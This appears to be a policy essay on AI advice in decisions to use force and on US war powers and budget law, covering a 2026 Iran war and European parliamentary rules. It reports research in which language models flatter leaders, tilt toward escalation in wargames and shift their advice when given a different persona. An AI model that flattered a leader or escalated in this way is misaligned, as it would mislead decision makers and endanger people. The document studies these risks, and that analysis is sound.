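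Real forecasting tools often come with a single impressive accuracy figure. Raven Sentry, a model that an American special forces unit built with contractors, reportedly predicted Taliban attacks with 70% accuracy between 2019 and 2021. A commander would also have needed its false alarm rate to judge how far to trust any one warning. In the policy report by Erskine, Benjamin Zala recommends that governments limit their uses of AI-assisted warning data, giving priority to tasks such as plotting evasive manoeuvres during an attack or verifying arms control agreements.

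A forecast of victory is shakier than a warning of attack because people can disagree afterwards about whether victory occurred. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, asks what success would mean for Ukraine: recovering Crimea, recovering everything Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. A model needs one definition before it can calculate anything. Renic thinks a sophisticated system would surely have predicted NATO's quick military victory in Libya in 2011. That prediction would have been correct but would have left out the country's subsequent collapse. He also doubts that data can capture will, morale and luck. In Vietnam, American officials had plenty of statistics but badly underestimated how long their enemy would keep fighting.

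People sometimes ignore accuracy figures altogether. In a wargame that Stanford researchers ran with national security experts, some teams learned that a new AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not. The researchers found no effect on what the teams recommended. With only 48 teams, they could have missed a modest effect, but the result gives reason to doubt that showing leaders an error rate will be enough to change their decisions.

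### Less time to object

Even if AI can cut work from days to seconds, as Admiral Cooper said during the war with Iran, an official who wants to object works no faster than before. A lawyer who doubts that an attack is imminent has to find the evidence, read it and write up the objection. If the recommendation already includes forces, timing and expected losses, the lawyer may have to answer it before the meeting ends. This is an inference from how offices work, and no experiment described here has tested it.

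Some evidence suggests that people rely more on advice under pressure. Horowitz and Kahn found that participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds differed in both what participants could see and how long they had, so the effect cannot be attributed to time alone.

The best-known wartime example, Israel's use of the AI targeting system Lavender in Gaza, is disputed. Renic quotes a journalist's report that Israeli personnel often took only 20 seconds to review each target the system suggested and served as a "rubber stamp". Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender followed the levels of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the commander who set that level made the more important decision, and even an operator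 who took twenty minutes to review a target would have been working within it. The same could happen to a leader's staff if someone decided in advance how probable an attack must be before the president hears about it.

Renic also worries about action bias, the tendency to prefer doing something to doing nothing. Goalkeepers facing a penalty usually dive, even when standing still would work better. He argues that a screen that keeps showing possible actions may train its users to take them. He has not measured this effect in a government. A well-designed system could also list "wait" as its first option.

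Faster analysis could also give a president more time to hear objections. If software finishes by nine in the morning an analysis that used to take all day, the rest of the day is left for debate. An enemy may not allow that time, and a president who wants to act may not want it. Renic recommends that governments deliberately keep some "slack" in the process, so that people can weigh political, legal and moral questions, and test such systems to find the points at which users can no longer realistically overrule them.

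### Advice that agrees with the leader

Language models tend to flatter leaders, as some human advisers long have, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like being agreed with. This tendency is usually called sycophancy. A president who asks, "How soon must we strike?" gives the model a strong hint about the answer he expects.

No one knows how a model would advise an actual president. Researchers have studied the question through wargames, and the most careful comparison with human experts is a Stanford study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or research, and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a fictional crisis near Taiwan. In the first move, an American carrier group faced a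 mass of small Chinese militia boats, and the teams had to recommend how to respond and whether to use a new AI weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams had to plan what to do next. The researchers then gave the same material to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, had each model play a whole team of six, and ran 80 games for each set-up.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI weapon pick targets. GPT-3.5 was the closest to the experts overall but also the most likely to fire at Chinese vessels, so agreement on most actions does not rule out a serious difference over opening fire.

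The models differed, so a change of supplier, such as the Department of Defense's move away from Claude, could change the advice without anyone intending it.

Small changes in the instructions also affected the models' choices. The president in the game had three priorities, in this order: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. When Lamparth and colleagues included these priorities in the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often. GPT-4 did not become more likely to attack, but it chose to hold fire less often. This is plausibly because the models gave most weight to the first priority. If so, a leader who says that the troops come first could get more forceful advice without asking for it.

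The models were poor at simulating disagreement. When they wrote out the discussion between the six advisers, it kept up what the researchers called a "farcical harmony". Telling the models that the players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to the choices. A chief of staff who asked such a model to argue both sides of a question might get the same opinion from each.

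Another team reported the opposite result in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024). AI players led two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, which both wanted the same province. Each player was either a "dove" that put peace above everything or a "hawk" that put other national interests first, and how often fighting broke out depended on the combination. The researchers warn against relying on the exact probabilities. The results may differ because these players wrote their own plans, while those at Stanford picked from a list. If a description of the adviser's character can change its advice, whoever writes that description can influence the decision, and the leader may not know that the description exists.

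Lamparth and colleagues cite an earlier study on the risk that language models could escalate a crisis unintentionally. In that 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues tested how the models behave as military and diplomatic decision makers. The concern is older than language models. When the US military first replaced human players with computer models in wargames, play became more "rational" and involved more use of nuclear weapons. Assaad and Williams cite a 2020 wargame in which AI systems interpreted human signals of deterrence poorly, which made escalation more likely.

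The Stanford models are at least two years old, and newer ones may choose differently. The human experts may also have been bolder than they would be in office, because nobody dies in a wargame. The most important limit is that the models made the decisions themselves instead of advising a person who could ask a follow-up question, lose patience or consult someone else. The aircraft experiments show how people respond to advice on a trivial task, while the wargames show how models choose in a serious crisis. To learn how AI advice would affect a decision for war, researchers would have to combine the two by giving some officials a model's advice in a simulated crisis, giving others none, and comparing their decisions.

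### Can AI advice improve a decision for war?

Leaders deciding without AI set a low standard for it to meet. Renic, who opposes most uses of AI in these decisions, concedes that people have always overestimated their chances of victory and underestimated their losses. Governments have gone to war out of revenge, fear and frustration. Experts also misjudge wars, as in February 2022, when Russian and Western analysts widely expected Ukraine to collapse quickly.

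Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes think AI could help leaders in a nuclear crisis recognise an adversary's fear. They call this quality "security dilemma sensibility", and it includes accepting that one's own actions may have caused the fear. They suggest that software could search past and present data for signs that analysts overlook. They test the idea on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and on Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983 that alarmed Moscow. These are thought experiments, so they show how such a tool might help but can't establish that it would. Wheeler and Holmes also warn against relying on it too much, because the trust that ends a crisis often comes from meeting face to face.

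Vold cites a study based on 30 interviews with NATO commanders and senior staff officers, which concluded that they rely on judgement, discretion and intuition when they plan. She wants AI to sharpen that intuition and leave the decision with the commander. AI could rank plans, draw diagrams that help a commander picture a complicated situation, and monitor the commander for exhaustion. On 12 September 2001 the advisers in the White House Situation Room had "eyes puffy from lack of sleep". A watch or ring that measures sleep and heart rate might show when such people are unfit to make decisions, but it would also create a very sensitive record of their health. Vold does not recommend any of these uses, and leaves her readers to weigh the benefits against the risks.

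Erskine (2024) named two dangers that would remain even if a person always made the final choice. The first is "misplaced responsibility". Leaders who rely on a system may come to feel that the duty of restraint has passed to it, and that they are not to blame if the war turns out to be unjust. The second is "predicted permissibility". The legal tests for using force, such as necessity and proportionality, require guesses about the future, on which reasonable people differ. A system that gives one confident answer can make these guesses look like settled facts, and officials may come to believe that a favourable score is what the law requires.

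Both dangers could affect how many people a leader needs to persuade. A prime minister who feels responsible for a war has a reason to want colleagues and parliament to share the responsibility. If the prime minister can point to a calculation, their support may feel less necessary, and doubters in the cabinet would have to argue against the calculation as well as the prime minister. Erskine argues that these dangers could arise, but she does not claim to have observed them in any government.

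Renic thinks AI could do harm even when its answers are correct, because it draws attention to questions that have numerical answers. Data cannot settle moral and political questions such as what a just peace would look like and how many lives it is worth. His objection is most convincing against a system that gives a leader the probability of winning. It is less convincing against the tool that Wheeler and Holmes have in mind, which would remind a frightened cabinet of a question it might forget to ask. If software gives advisers three explanations for an enemy's troop movements, with the evidence for each, they can debate which is right, whereas they would mostly just accept a score of 87. The Israeli experiments offer some support for the idea that design matters, since explanations made people more thoughtful, at least about targets.

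Ashley Deeks, who contributed to Erskine's report, says governments should not replace people with machines in these decisions unless the machines are more accurate. She adds that an adversary may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's. Her condition is almost impossible to check for advice on whether to go to war, because each such decision is made only once. It is easier to check for warning systems. A government could run a new system alongside its existing ones for several years, without acting on its alarms, and count how many were false.

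## Using force without a vote of the legislature

A false alarm matters legally as well as strategically, because the threat of an attack is one ground on which a president may use force without asking Congress. A president can also avoid a vote by approving a response before a crisis, for officers or machines to carry out later. Once fighting begins, government lawyers can argue that it is too limited or too safe to count as "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution. These arguments all predate military AI. Software could strengthen each of them, but the war with Iran has shown how much a president can do without relying on it.

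### A warning as grounds for a strike

The Supreme Court accepted during the Civil War that a president may repel a sudden attack without waiting for Congress. It is usually easy to prove that an attack has happened, but a claim that one is coming is a forecast, and the government that wants to strike first normally holds most of the evidence for it.

Suppose an AI decision-support system that tracks missile units puts the chance of an attack on an American base within twelve hours at 80%. A government lawyer defending a strike ordered without a vote of Congress could cite the figure as a finding made before the strike, by a system with no career or party to protect. To challenge the figure, members of Congress would need to know how often the system raises false alarms.

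Legislators would also need to know who set the probability threshold at which the software reports an "imminent" attack. If officials lower it from 80% to 40%, they will have more occasions to strike even though the enemy has done nothing new. *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (Deeks 2018) distinguishes intentional abuse of such algorithms from unintentional misuse that leads to worse decisions. An outsider who saw only the warning could not tell which had occurred.

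The Trump administration does not seem to have needed such a warning to use force against Iran. Its first notice to Congress cited the Iranian government's support for terrorism and its military capabilities, but did not address why the president had acted without authorisation (Manes 2026, *White House Submits Iran War Powers Report to Congress*). In a May discussion summarised in Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution*, Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, said that officials had declined to substantiate any imminent threat. A president who can start a war without proving imminence gains little from an AI system's finding that a threat is imminent. The finding would matter more if the president needed help from someone who insisted on proof, such as an ally with an air base or an undecided senator.

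A recorded warning could also work against the president. The War Powers Resolution requires a report, and starts the 60-day clock, when forces enter "situations where imminent involvement in hostilities is clearly indicated by the circumstances". If a system has logged that an attack on American forces is likely, officials will find it harder to claim that hostilities are not imminent, but Congress would first have to obtain the log.

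### Approving the response in advance

In *Delegating war initiation to machines* (2024), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who served as a National Security Council lawyer in 2021 and 2022, asks whether a leader may hand the decision to use force to a machine. She argues that hypersonic missiles and other forms of "hyperwar", meaning war too fast for people to direct, may lead states to believe they need systems that can begin using force on their own. In her view, a state that fields such a system has in effect delegated a decision to start a war, so it should check whether its laws allow the leader to delegate that decision, as it would if the leader had given the power to a general.

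In UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, Deeks says that President Eisenhower allowed seven military officials to launch nuclear weapons, and that more recent presidents have let the military begin offensive cyber operations without presidential approval. Presidents often classify these delegations. Deeks asks whether they are constitutional, whether Congress may limit them and, if not, whether it can at least require the president to report them. She warns that civilians may lose some of their command over the military, that the person who receives the power may not act as the president intended, and that outsiders may not be able to tell who made a particular decision.

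An officer whose instructions do not fit the situation can hesitate, telephone a superior or ask what the president would have wanted, whereas a machine will apply its rule or model anyway. But lawyers can read a simple rule in advance, which they can't do with an officer's judgement.

It therefore matters how much the rule leaves the system to decide. When a ship's gun automatically shoots down an incoming missile, people have already made every important decision, so this looks like the use of a weapon. A system that decides whether troop movements amount to preparations for an attack, and then strikes the launch sites, makes the decision that the president or Congress is supposed to make, which looks like a delegation of power. Many possible systems fall between these two.

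A president also cannot delegate authority that he does not have. If he may repel a sudden attack without Congress, he can probably let a system do the same, but he cannot let it start a war that he could not lawfully start himself. A system might easily cross that boundary. In one of Deeks's examples, a state allows its cyber systems to respond to attacks on its military installations by causing physical damage through implants, which are hidden programs already placed in the attacker's networks. Disabling the computers carrying out the attack looks like defence, but wrecking a power station in the same country looks like a new use of force. The officials who write the system's rules decide which of these it may do, possibly years before the attack.

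Deeks's earlier article, *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, looks at cyber operations and the legislatures of the United States, Britain and France, which already struggle to keep a role in military decisions abroad. Many constitutions let the executive answer a sudden attack alone, and executives are better placed to collect secret information and act on it quickly. Conflict has also shifted towards smaller operations, which the public is less likely to notice and which need less support from legislators. Legislators have to find out what happened and try to hold the government to account afterwards.

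Autonomous cyber tools could bring two states into a serious confrontation without advance notice, which would make it harder for legislatures to control the use of force. Deeks warns that "key vestiges of democratic accountability" may disappear unless legislatures secure a role now. She also expects defence ministries to gain influence at the expense of foreign and justice ministries.

Governments can unintentionally delegate the decision to go to war. Deeks's 2018 article opens with a story in which an Estonian soldier on the Russian border accidentally fires his rifle, and armed robots on both sides open fire within a second. Both governments had presumably approved return fire, but neither had approved a war.

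The delegations to officers and officials did happen, but Deeks's examples of delegation to machines are hypothetical. She argues from what the technology could do and from how executives have used older powers. Her argument is a good reason to settle the legal question early, but it does not show that any president has delegated such powers to a machine.

### When bombing does not count as hostilities

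Congress and the executive have disagreed about the meaning of "hostilities" since the 1970s. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution*, which treats the war as illegal, traces the disagreement. The House committee that handled the War Powers bill in 1973 said it had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because the new word was broader. "Hostilities" included "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired" if there was a clear and present danger of armed conflict. Two years later, the State Department's legal adviser defined the word more narrowly, requiring American units to be "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces".

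The Obama administration relied on a narrow reading in 2011, when its bombing of Libya passed 60 days. It had first reported the operation as hostilities. It then argued, against the view of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, that four features together took the operation outside the law:

1. The mission was limited, with American forces supporting NATO under a UN Security Council resolution.
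2. American forces faced little danger, partly because none were on the ground.
3. The absence of ground troops also made escalation unlikely.
4. The means were limited to suppressing air defences and to a small number of drone strikes.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee disagreed. With strong bipartisan support, it approved legislation stating that the operations, including "precision strikes by unmanned aerial vehicles," were hostilities.

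In 2025 the Trump administration put much more weight on the second feature. It had been bombing boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it accused of carrying drugs, and in November the campaign reached the 60-day limit. An anonymous senior official told the *Washington Post* that the law concerns putting American service members "in harm's way". The official argued that the strikes did not do this, because most used drones launched from ships too far away for the boats' crews to threaten. Just Security objects that the administration had reported the same kind of strike to Congress in September, which made sense only if it considered that strike hostilities.

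Uncrewed forces extend this argument because they can keep the risk to troops low in almost any operation. In Libya, low risk was one of four conditions, and the others included limits on the mission and the weapons. If low risk alone is enough, an executive can keep an operation outside the 60-day limit by replacing crews with machines, however many people the machines kill. The 1975 definition has a similar effect, since people who cannot shoot back are not exchanging fire. Under this reasoning, the limit would apply to a small raid by soldiers but not to a year of drone attacks.

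The executive's position is partly reasonable. Congress passed the law during the Vietnam War, when the government was conscripting Americans and tens of thousands of them died, and a campaign that endangers no Americans requires less sacrifice from the public. But a drone's distance from its target protects only the people who operate it. The country under attack can retaliate against a base or a merchant ship elsewhere. The 1973 committee's definition accounts for that danger because it depends on how close the two sides are to armed conflict.

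AI could strengthen the low-risk argument in two ways, both inferred from how the law and the systems work. Software that flies drones or selects their targets lets a small crew run a larger campaign from a safe distance. An AI decision-support system could also forecast casualties and retaliation, and two of the four Libya conditions are forecasts of that kind. A lawyer could then attach a score for the likelihood of escalation instead of writing that it was unlikely. The boat strikes show that neither use of AI is necessary, because the official's argument would apply equally to drones that people steer by hand.

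Automated self-defence also fits an executive-branch legal theory that Brookings describes. A 1980 Justice Department opinion suggested that strictly defensive action might not "introduce" forces into hostilities at all. The Biden administration used this approach for its operations against the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. A president could send a ship into a dangerous strait and still present its automated weapons as defensive by design if they fire only after someone fires at them. Congress would still be entitled to a report, because in 2023 it began requiring one after any attack involving American forces, offensive or defensive. That report does not start the 60-day clock.

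### The Iran war and the 60-day clock

President Trump notified Congress of the Iran war on 2 March 2026, two days after it began. *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson 2026) therefore puts the deadline for ending it at 1 May. Congress had not authorised the war, and Trump does not appear to have claimed the extra 30 days that the War Powers Resolution allows for a withdrawal.

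On 1 May Trump told congressional leaders that the law no longer applied. He wrote that there had been no exchange of fire since he ordered a ceasefire on 7 April, and that the hostilities that began on 28 February "have terminated", according to Roll Call's *Hostilities with Iran terminated, Trump says in war powers letter* (2026). In the same letter he called the threat from Iran "significant", as PBS's *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* notes. Hegseth had already told senators that the 60-day clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire".

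The United States kept using force during that ceasefire. American forces began a blockade of Iranian ports on 13 April, and six days later a destroyer fired on and disabled an Iranian ship. On 4 May they began protecting merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and shot down Iranian drones and missiles. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the next day that Iran had attacked American forces more than ten times since the ceasefire. A letter to Trump published by Senator Tim Kaine's office argued that the blockade alone amounted to hostilities. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it "a defensive measure", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump calls it a war, then a 'military conflict.'* (2026).

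Trump's claim that the clock had stopped was a stronger version of an old argument. During clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, the Reagan administration reported each exchange of fire as a separate event, so the 60-day clock never ran out even though the conflict lasted at least ten months. The Obama administration did something similar in the first months of its campaign against Islamic State, as did the Biden administration in Iraq and Syria. Finucane calls the method "salami slicing". Anderson explains that earlier presidents mostly used it for incidents they could plausibly treat as unrelated, whereas Trump was threatening to resume the same war at any moment.

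The president resumed the war on 7 July, when American forces struck Iran after it attacked merchant ships in the strait. His second notice to Congress, dated 10 July, described the strikes as "defensive" and "limited", and based them on his constitutional authority as commander in chief and his duty to protect Americans, according to Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026) reports that the letter opened a new 60-day window. Counted from the date of the notice, that window closed around 8 September without authorisation from Congress. None of the reports on the war cited here records a formal legal argument for continuing past that date. In September Vice President JD Vance told reporters, "I wouldn't call it a war right now", because major combat had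 lasted only about six weeks.

Congress voted on the war repeatedly, but the House and Senate agreed only once, when they adopted the concurrent resolution of 23 June. The White House said the vote had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026). A day later, after Trump confronted Republican senators over lunch, the Senate rejected a joint resolution, the kind that can bind a president. Two Republicans who changed sides said they wanted to leave room for negotiations with Iran.

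The House passed another resolution in July, while the Senate rejected a similar one, as Associated Press' *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026) reports. By Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48*, the Senate's November vote was the 21st on war powers since the conflict began. These were the main ones:

| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Result | Source |
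|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | House | Rejected, 213–214 | Anderson |
| 30 April | Senate | Rejected, 47–50 | Anderson |
| 19 May | Senate | Voted to bring a joint resolution to the floor | Brookings |
| 23 June | Senate | Adopted a House-passed resolution, 50–48 | ABC News |
| 24 June | Senate | Rejected a joint resolution | Roll Call |
| 23 July | House | Passed a second resolution | Associated Press |
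| 15 September | House | Passed a third resolution, 220–204 | Outlook India |
| 24 September | Senate | Rejected a House-passed resolution, 49–50 | Murray |
| 19 November | Senate | Rejected the September resolution, 48–51 | CBS News |

The June resolution might still matter in court. Anderson explains that judges who declined to hear earlier war powers cases often did so because Congress as a whole had not taken a position against the president. He wrote in May, before the vote, that even a resolution without legal force could help show that Congress opposed the president. Representative Gregory Meeks introduced a measure in July to make the House sue, and campaigners were still urging Congress to go to court in September, according to Common Dreams' *'We Are in a Constitutional Crisis'*.

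In early December the war was continuing without authorisation. *Senate rejects measure restricting Trump's authority to launch further Iran strikes* (Weiss, 2026) reports that American forces had struck Iran's Qeshm Island in November and that the administration again called the strikes defensive. Senators were negotiating over a funding ban that would also cover the blockade. Trump says he has money for the campaign until the end of January, according to *US Congress discusses limits on funding operations against Iran* (UA.News).

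Democrats will take control of both chambers in January, with 56 senators and a projected 258 House members. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives to join them. They need far fewer votes to refuse new money.

### Did AI help the president avoid Congress?

No source cited here links AI to the administration's failure to seek a vote. Anderson's detailed account of its legal position does not mention the technology. He attributes the outcome to generous readings of the statute, courts reluctant to intervene and legislators who support a president of their own party. The military used AI to find targets in Iran, but that concerns how it fought the war, not who approved it. Deeks does connect autonomy with weaker legislatures, but as a warning about the future.

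AI could also help a president wage war without a vote in a less direct way, by letting the military find and hit more targets each day. The War Powers Resolution limits how many days a president can fight without authorization from Congress, but not how many strikes the military can carry out in that time. Congress set the limit at 60 days in 1973, when planning a campaign took far more people and time. The first phase of the Iran war included more than 13,500 strikes in 38 days and ended three weeks before the deadline.

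Nobody knows how much AI shortened that first phase, and the war was still going on nine months after it began, despite the speed. The president kept it going by claiming that a ceasefire had stopped the clock, a claim that faster targeting did not strengthen.

### The case for acting without a vote

The executive's main argument for using force without a vote is speed. If a constitution required a vote before any response to an incoming missile, the country could not in practice defend itself in time.

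Advance delegation can be defended on similar grounds. Officials who write a rule in peacetime have weeks to consult lawyers, test it in exercises and revise it, whereas a president woken by an alarm may have ten minutes. Deeks does not argue that every such delegation is unlawful. A narrow one has the best claim to be lawful, such as a rule that lets a system shoot down incoming missiles over a named base, forbids it to strike the launchers and makes a named commander responsible for switching it off. An instruction to "respond as necessary" would be much harder to justify, because no one could say later whether the machine had exceeded it.

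Some presidents deny that Congress can set a deadline at all. Semafor's *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push* reports that Trump told reporters on 1 May that he did not think the 60-day limit was constitutional. Nixon said much the same when he vetoed the War Powers Resolution, which set the limit. The executive's lawyers have often been more cautious. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 1980 that Congress may in general impose the limit, and in 1993 that it would be constitutional "in most circumstances".

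Speed, at least, is no reason to put off a vote on a blockade that has already lasted for weeks.

### Emergency exceptions in Britain and Germany

The British prime minister has more discretion to use force than the American president. The government can deploy the armed forces under the royal prerogative, a set of powers inherited from the Crown, and no statute requires a vote. After the House of Commons voted on the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a convention developed that MPs should have a chance to debate military action before it begins, except in an emergency. The government acknowledged the convention in 2011. In 2013 MPs rejected strikes on Syria by 285 votes to 272, and David Cameron, the prime minister, did not go ahead.

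A convention binds governments only as far as they feel bound by it. In 2015 a Royal Air Force drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria, where MPs had not approved military action. Cameron told the Commons afterwards and justified the strike as self-defence against attacks that Khan was planning. Later prime ministers ordered strikes on Syria in 2018 and on the Houthis in 2024 without a prior vote. The Khan strike combined an uncrewed aircraft with a claim of imminent attack based on secret intelligence, years before a government could have cited a language model. An AI forecast would give a prime minister more secret evidence for the same kind of claim, and MPs would have no more access to it than to the intelligence.

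Germany's Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005 requires the government to get the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before it sends soldiers abroad on an armed operation. The government's request must state the mission, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, their capabilities, the planned duration, and the expected costs and funding. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it, and it can withdraw its consent later. A small deployment can go ahead unless a parliamentary group or at least 5% of members ask for a full debate within seven days.

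The Act has a short exception for imminent danger, the executive's strongest argument for acting alone. The government may act first if it cannot wait, or if a public debate would endanger people it is trying to rescue. It must then ask the Bundestag for consent immediately, rather than after 60 days, and end the operation if the Bundestag refuses. A simple majority can stop the operation without facing a veto.

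In 2015 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on an evacuation from Libya that German soldiers had carried out in 2011. It held that judges may fully review whether the danger was imminent. A government that relied on an AI warning might therefore have to defend the warning in court.

Under the same ruling, if an operation is over before the Bundestag can consider it, the government must inform members promptly but does not need their consent afterwards. An automated counter-attack in self-defence could be over within minutes. The Bundestag would then be informed of the attack but would have no operation left to vote on, unless the other state struck back.

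## Spending without prior budget approval

The German government must tell the Bundestag the likely cost of a military operation before it deploys soldiers. Congress usually has no such estimate when it votes on American military spending, because it funds the forces in advance and the president later decides where to send them. Congress controls the spending by specifying what each sum is for and forbidding officials to spend more. Several laws relax that control, and presidents used them long before the military had AI planners.

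### How budget law restrains force

The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law, and Congress writes appropriations in detail. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a draft for the 2027 budget year, would set aside $56,052,343,000 for the pay and related costs of the active-duty Army and a separate $42,886,747,000 for those of the active-duty Navy. Officials could not use either sum to buy missiles unless another provision let them move the money.

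The Congressional Research Service's *Government Shutdowns* (2026) explains that each appropriation has a purpose, an amount and a period in which officials may commit the money. The Constitution limits that period to two years for appropriations to raise and support armies.

The Antideficiency Act, a set of rules dating back to 1870, enforces these limits. It forbids officials to take on obligations before Congress has provided the money or beyond the amount provided. An obligation is a binding commitment to pay, such as a signed contract, and the payment may follow months later. Congress wrote the first of these rules to stop "coercive deficiencies", in which agencies used up a year's money in a few months and then asked for more. Congress often provided it rather than let a public service stop.

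The Act also bars most unpaid work for the government, so agencies must send many staff home when their funding lapses, as they did for 42 days in late 2025. Work can continue if other money is available, another law authorises it or it falls under an exception for emergencies, so a lapse does not necessarily stop a military operation.

A military can fire missiles it already has without taking on new debt to a supplier, but it can't replace them without doing so. This suggests that budget law restrains a long war more than a short one.

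### The main exceptions

The table sets out four legal routes around these limits. The terms for transfers are those of the 2019 defence appropriations law.

| Legal route | Who makes the finding | What it makes available | How Congress can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | The president | No money directly, but powers in other laws | A joint resolution, which the president can veto |
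| Emergency military construction (10 U.S.C. 2808) | The president declares an emergency requiring the armed forces; the defence secretary chooses the projects | Construction money not yet committed | End the emergency or change the law |
| Transfer authority | The defence secretary, with approval from the White House budget office | Up to $6 billion from other defence accounts | Refuse the item beforehand, or cut the authority in the next yearly law |
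| Feed and Forage Act | The defence secretary, or the homeland security secretary for the Coast Guard | Permission to buy basic supplies on credit | Change the law, or refuse to pay the debts later |

### The border wall emergency

By 1973 Congress had passed more than 470 laws giving presidents special powers in a national emergency. A Senate committee concluded that these powers were enough "to rule the country without reference to normal constitutional process". Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority to Repurpose Funds for Border Barrier Construction*. A president must now name the powers he intends to use, publish the declaration and account for the resulting spending every six months. An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. At the end of 2019, 34 emergencies were in force,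 some decades old.

The Act does not define an emergency, and Congress needs a joint resolution to end one.

President Trump tested these rules in 2019. He had asked for $5.7 billion for barriers on the Mexican border, and after a partial government shutdown Congress gave him $1.375 billion. On 15 February he signed the spending law and declared a national emergency. His administration planned to use the emergency to take another $3.6 billion from military construction. It also planned to get $2.5 billion through a law on fighting drug smuggling and $601 million from a Treasury fund of seized assets, neither of which depended on the emergency.

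The construction power, section 2808, dates from 1982. It applies when an emergency "requires use of the armed forces" and covers construction needed to support that use. Before Trump's proclamation, presidents had invoked it twice, during the 1990 build-up against Iraq and after the attacks of September 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Background* (2019). They mostly used it for bases abroad. Trump's proclamation said that the border emergency required the armed forces but did not describe what they would do there.

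In September 2019 the defence secretary put about 127 approved construction projects on hold and redirected their money to 11 sections of border barrier. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Funding for Southwest Border Barriers* reports that the projects would stay on hold until Congress funded them again. The administration had already asked for $3.6 billion to replace the money. Legislators who opposed the wall had to choose between replacing money spent against their wishes and losing projects in their own districts. Agencies had once put Congress in a similar position by overspending.

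In March 2019, Congress passed a resolution to end the emergency. Trump vetoed it the next day, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, short of the two-thirds majority required. He vetoed a second resolution later that year. A federal judge in Texas barred the use of the construction money. A judge in California did the same but suspended the order during the appeal. A third judge, in Washington, dismissed the House's lawsuit for lack of standing.

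### Moving money without an emergency

The $2.5 billion came through a less familiar route, a standing law that lets the Department of Defense help other agencies block drug-smuggling corridors, including by building roads and fences. The department must notify Congress of such construction projects if they cost $750,000 or less, but the law does not require notice of larger ones.

The department had already committed much of that year's counterdrug money, so it moved funds in from other accounts, beginning with $1 billion meant for Army personnel. The 2019 appropriations law allowed transfers only for "unforeseen military requirements" and never for an item that Congress had refused. The House defence committees objected, but the department went ahead, breaking a long-standing arrangement with them and departing from its own regulations.

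A California judge found that the transfers broke both conditions, since Congress had refused the wall money and the need for it was not unforeseen. An appeals court agreed when it refused to suspend the judge's order. The Supreme Court nevertheless let the spending go ahead while the case continued, and by mid-September the department had signed contracts committing $1.9 billion, before the courts could reach a final judgment.

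Congress can narrow the transfer power more easily than it can end an emergency, because it sets the terms in each year's appropriations law. It can also attach other conditions to the money, although the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* notes that presidents sometimes claim such a condition exceeds Congress's power. For 2020, the House approved a ban on using defence money for the border wall, but the final law omitted it.

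### Buying supplies on credit

The Feed and Forage Act allows the department to buy some necessities before Congress has provided the money. PolicyRisk's *Title 41, §6301* reproduces the modern text, which covers items such as clothing, food, forage, fuel, quarters and transport. The secretary must tell Congress immediately when using this power and report the estimated debt every three months.

The Act lets the department take on debts, but the Treasury can pay them only if Congress appropriates the money. Congress could in theory refuse, but the troops would already have used the fuel and the supplier would be waiting for payment. The Act does not cover missiles, drones or software, so it would help a president keep an army in the field but not equip it with new weapons.

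### Where AI could weaken budget control

No source cited here reports that officials used AI to justify an emergency, move money or buy on credit. Each route described here is an inference based on a documented practice.

An AI system could supply evidence for the finding needed to release the money. A president hardly needs such evidence under the National Emergencies Act, which does not define an emergency and, in the 2019 case, did not require him to prove one. A forecast would be more useful for justifying a transfer of funds, because judges have examined whether the military need was unforeseen. If a model predicted a wave of drone attacks on American bases, the defence secretary could cite the prediction, perhaps properly, when moving money to buy interceptors. But if the system had been predicting the same attacks for a year, its records would show that the department had foreseen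 the need and could have asked Congress for the money.

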